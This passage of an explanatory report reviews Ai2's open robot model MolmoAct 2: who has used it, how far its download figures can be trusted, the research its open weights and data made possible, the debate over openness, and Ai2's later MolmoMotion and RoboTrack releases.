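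Hugging Face's LeRobot version doesn't include MolmoAct2-Think. In June, Hugging Face's guide listed support as "coming soon", but by August that phrase was gone and Think still hadn't been added. People who want depth reasoning have to use Ai2's own code. That code is also better for reproducing the published results, because the LeRobot version stores some training values less precisely to save memory and so doesn't repeat Ai2's training exactly.

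### Who has used it?

The most ambitious known use is a gene-editing pilot in Le Cong's laboratory at Stanford, which wants to automate much of its bench work. The arm moves samples and operates benchtop equipment. According to Ai2's announcement, the laboratory tried several general-purpose robot models fine-tuned to its workflow and concluded that MolmoAct 2 showed strong potential.

Ai2 doesn't name the other models or publish success rates or trial counts, so outsiders can't check the comparison. MolmoAct 2's scores on the two wet-laboratory tasks in the Cortex AI test suggest that someone has to stand by to correct the arm.

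Ten days after the release, Binh Pham, a robotics software engineer at LiveKit, won a San Francisco hackathon by connecting the model to a voice-controlled robot. Ai2's *MolmoAct 2 shows what open models can unlock for robotics* (2026) quotes Pham as saying that the robot did jobs it hadn't been trained on, and that this was "like the GPT-2 moment of robotics". The comparison fits in one respect, since GPT-2 was also impressive and unreliable. But Ai2 chose the story and doesn't report the number of attempts, so the story mainly shows that one skilled engineer could get the model working over a weekend.

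RoboPapers' *Ep#87*, a podcast episode with the two lead authors, mentions people running experiments in their own laboratories and homes, but it is hard to tell how many. Ai2 reported more than 400,000 downloads by 28 May. Ai2 (2026) says in its June newsletter that the figure covers "MolmoAct 2 and its associated artifacts", without a breakdown. The figure therefore counts files, and one person can download many. The YAM data alone has 737 sub-datasets, so if each counts separately, about 540 complete copies of that data would be enough to reach 400,000.

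Hugging Face showed 3,359 downloads of the base model for one month in the summer. That figure leaves out many users, because Ai2 recommends the specialised versions to people who want to run a robot directly. Still, the community seems much more likely to number in the thousands than in the hundreds of thousands.

### What researchers did with the open parts

Much of the outside research on MolmoAct 2 needed only the weights. This includes the study tracing which connections carry an object's location to the action expert, the critic that Kim and colleagues used to guide movements, and the faster version for Nvidia's Jetson Thor. The tracing study also covered π0.5, whose weights are public too.

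Other work depended on the data. Hancock and colleagues couldn't have retrained the model on nearly the same recordings without it. The blog project that tested the SO-100/101 version could separate set-ups that Ai2 had trained on from ones it hadn't, and so check whether the model had memorised them. With a closed dataset, nobody outside the developer can be sure that a test is new to the model. Other developers trained π0.5 on Ai2's two-arm recordings, which gave YAM owners a second model to choose from.

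### The arguments for and against openness

Fang and colleagues write that closed models slow science and keep people from adapting them to their own robots. In the announcement, Ai2 argues that sharing models, data and code can help the field address MolmoAct 2's remaining weaknesses. RoboPapers adds that open models help researchers learn which data is important. This is expensive to find out in robotics because every hour of data takes an operator's time.

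When the first MolmoAct came out, Ranjay Krishna said that publishing the code, weights and evaluations resolves the "black box problem" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This goes too far, because people can examine a published network but still have to work out what its billions of numbers do. Think's weights have been public for seven months, and it is still unclear whether its depth map affects the robot's movements.

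Developers of closed AI models usually cite competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. OpenAI gave both in 2023 when it withheld the details of GPT-4's training, and both apply to robots. Recordings are expensive to make, and rivals can use them as soon as they are published. Ai2's data has already helped other people adapt π0.5, the model Ai2 most wants to beat. A nonprofit can accept this more easily than a company like Physical Intelligence, which, Jiafei Duan told The AI Economy, has billions of dollars of investment behind it.

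A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or control how people use them, so Ai2 can't make anyone follow the safety advice in MolmoAct 2's model card. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a careless user. The present risk from a slow tabletop arm is modest, and the owner's hardware limits provide most of the protection whether or not the weights are public. The safety argument for keeping weights private will become stronger as robots get more capable.

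Privacy and other people's rights are another obstacle, since recordings from homes and workplaces can show people who never agreed to publication. For example, a later Ai2 benchmark leaves out the video for 42 clips from another group's dataset, so users have to request access separately, according to PyTorchKR's *Ai2, 실제 로봇 조작 영상용 포인트 추적 벤치마크와 시뮬레이션 학습 데이터 RoboTrack* (2026).

Even so, more developers are publishing robot data. Allshire and colleagues presented their two-arm dataset in June, and Scale AI, which sells training data, released its first open robot recordings in October. *FineART* (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes 40,543 episodes with a label for each step of a task, such as cutting a box open or unfolding the flaps. Most of MolmoAct 2's recordings have one instruction for the whole task. The model tends to move on after a failed step, and step-by-step labels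 might help with this.

### Ai2's robot work since May

Ai2 has since released two related projects, neither of which replaces MolmoAct 2. MolmoMotion, released in June, predicts how objects will move. According to Ai2, it takes an image, a set of points on an object and an instruction, such as to move and rotate a bowl, and forecasts each point's path through 3D space over the next few seconds. Duan and Krishna from the MolmoAct 2 team co-wrote the *MolmoMotion* paper (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

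A bowl can follow the same path whether a person or a robot lifts it. Ai2 argues on its *MolmoMotion* page that a model can therefore learn about motion from videos of people and apply it to robots. This avoids a weakness of MolmoAct 2, which uses joint angles that mean something different on every arm. A robot still needs a controller to turn the bowl's path into its own movements. In its July newsletter, Ai2 (2026) says MolmoMotion's forecasts let a robot learn tasks from far fewer demonstrations. Ai2 published the model's weights, code and training data drawn from 1.16 million videos.

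RoboTrack, a benchmark from 23 November, tests how well trackers follow a point on an object through a video, including when the gripper hides it. According to Ai2's announcement, it has 307 videos, some from MolmoAct 2, in which people marked and checked 2,522 points. Existing trackers did worse on it than on older robot benchmarks. The strongest tracker's score fell from 70.5 to 63.9 on a 100-point scale that covers both a point's position and whether it is visible, according to PyTorchKR.

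Ai2 also released simulated training data and two improved trackers. The better one, RoboTracker-Warp, gained 2.1 points. PyTorchKR attributes 1.2 of those points to Ai2's new data and the rest to extra training on an older dataset. RoboTracker-Warp's licence forbids commercial use, but the other tracker has the same Apache 2.0 licence as MolmoAct 2. Ai2 has used one of the new trackers on a real robot to help guide a pipette in wet-laboratory tasks. MolmoAct 2 often fails at the kind of precise work needed to line up a pipette tip with a tube, so a tracker could be a useful addition.

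MolmoAct 2 was still the newest MolmoAct in Ai2's list of releases on 3 December 2026. Molmo 3, which came out that day with open weights, data and code, would be a natural backbone for a successor. Outsiders could try this themselves with Molmo 3's 4-billion-parameter version and the published robot data. Repeating pre-training and post-training would take roughly 8,000 GPU-hours, plus some work to fit the action expert to the new model.
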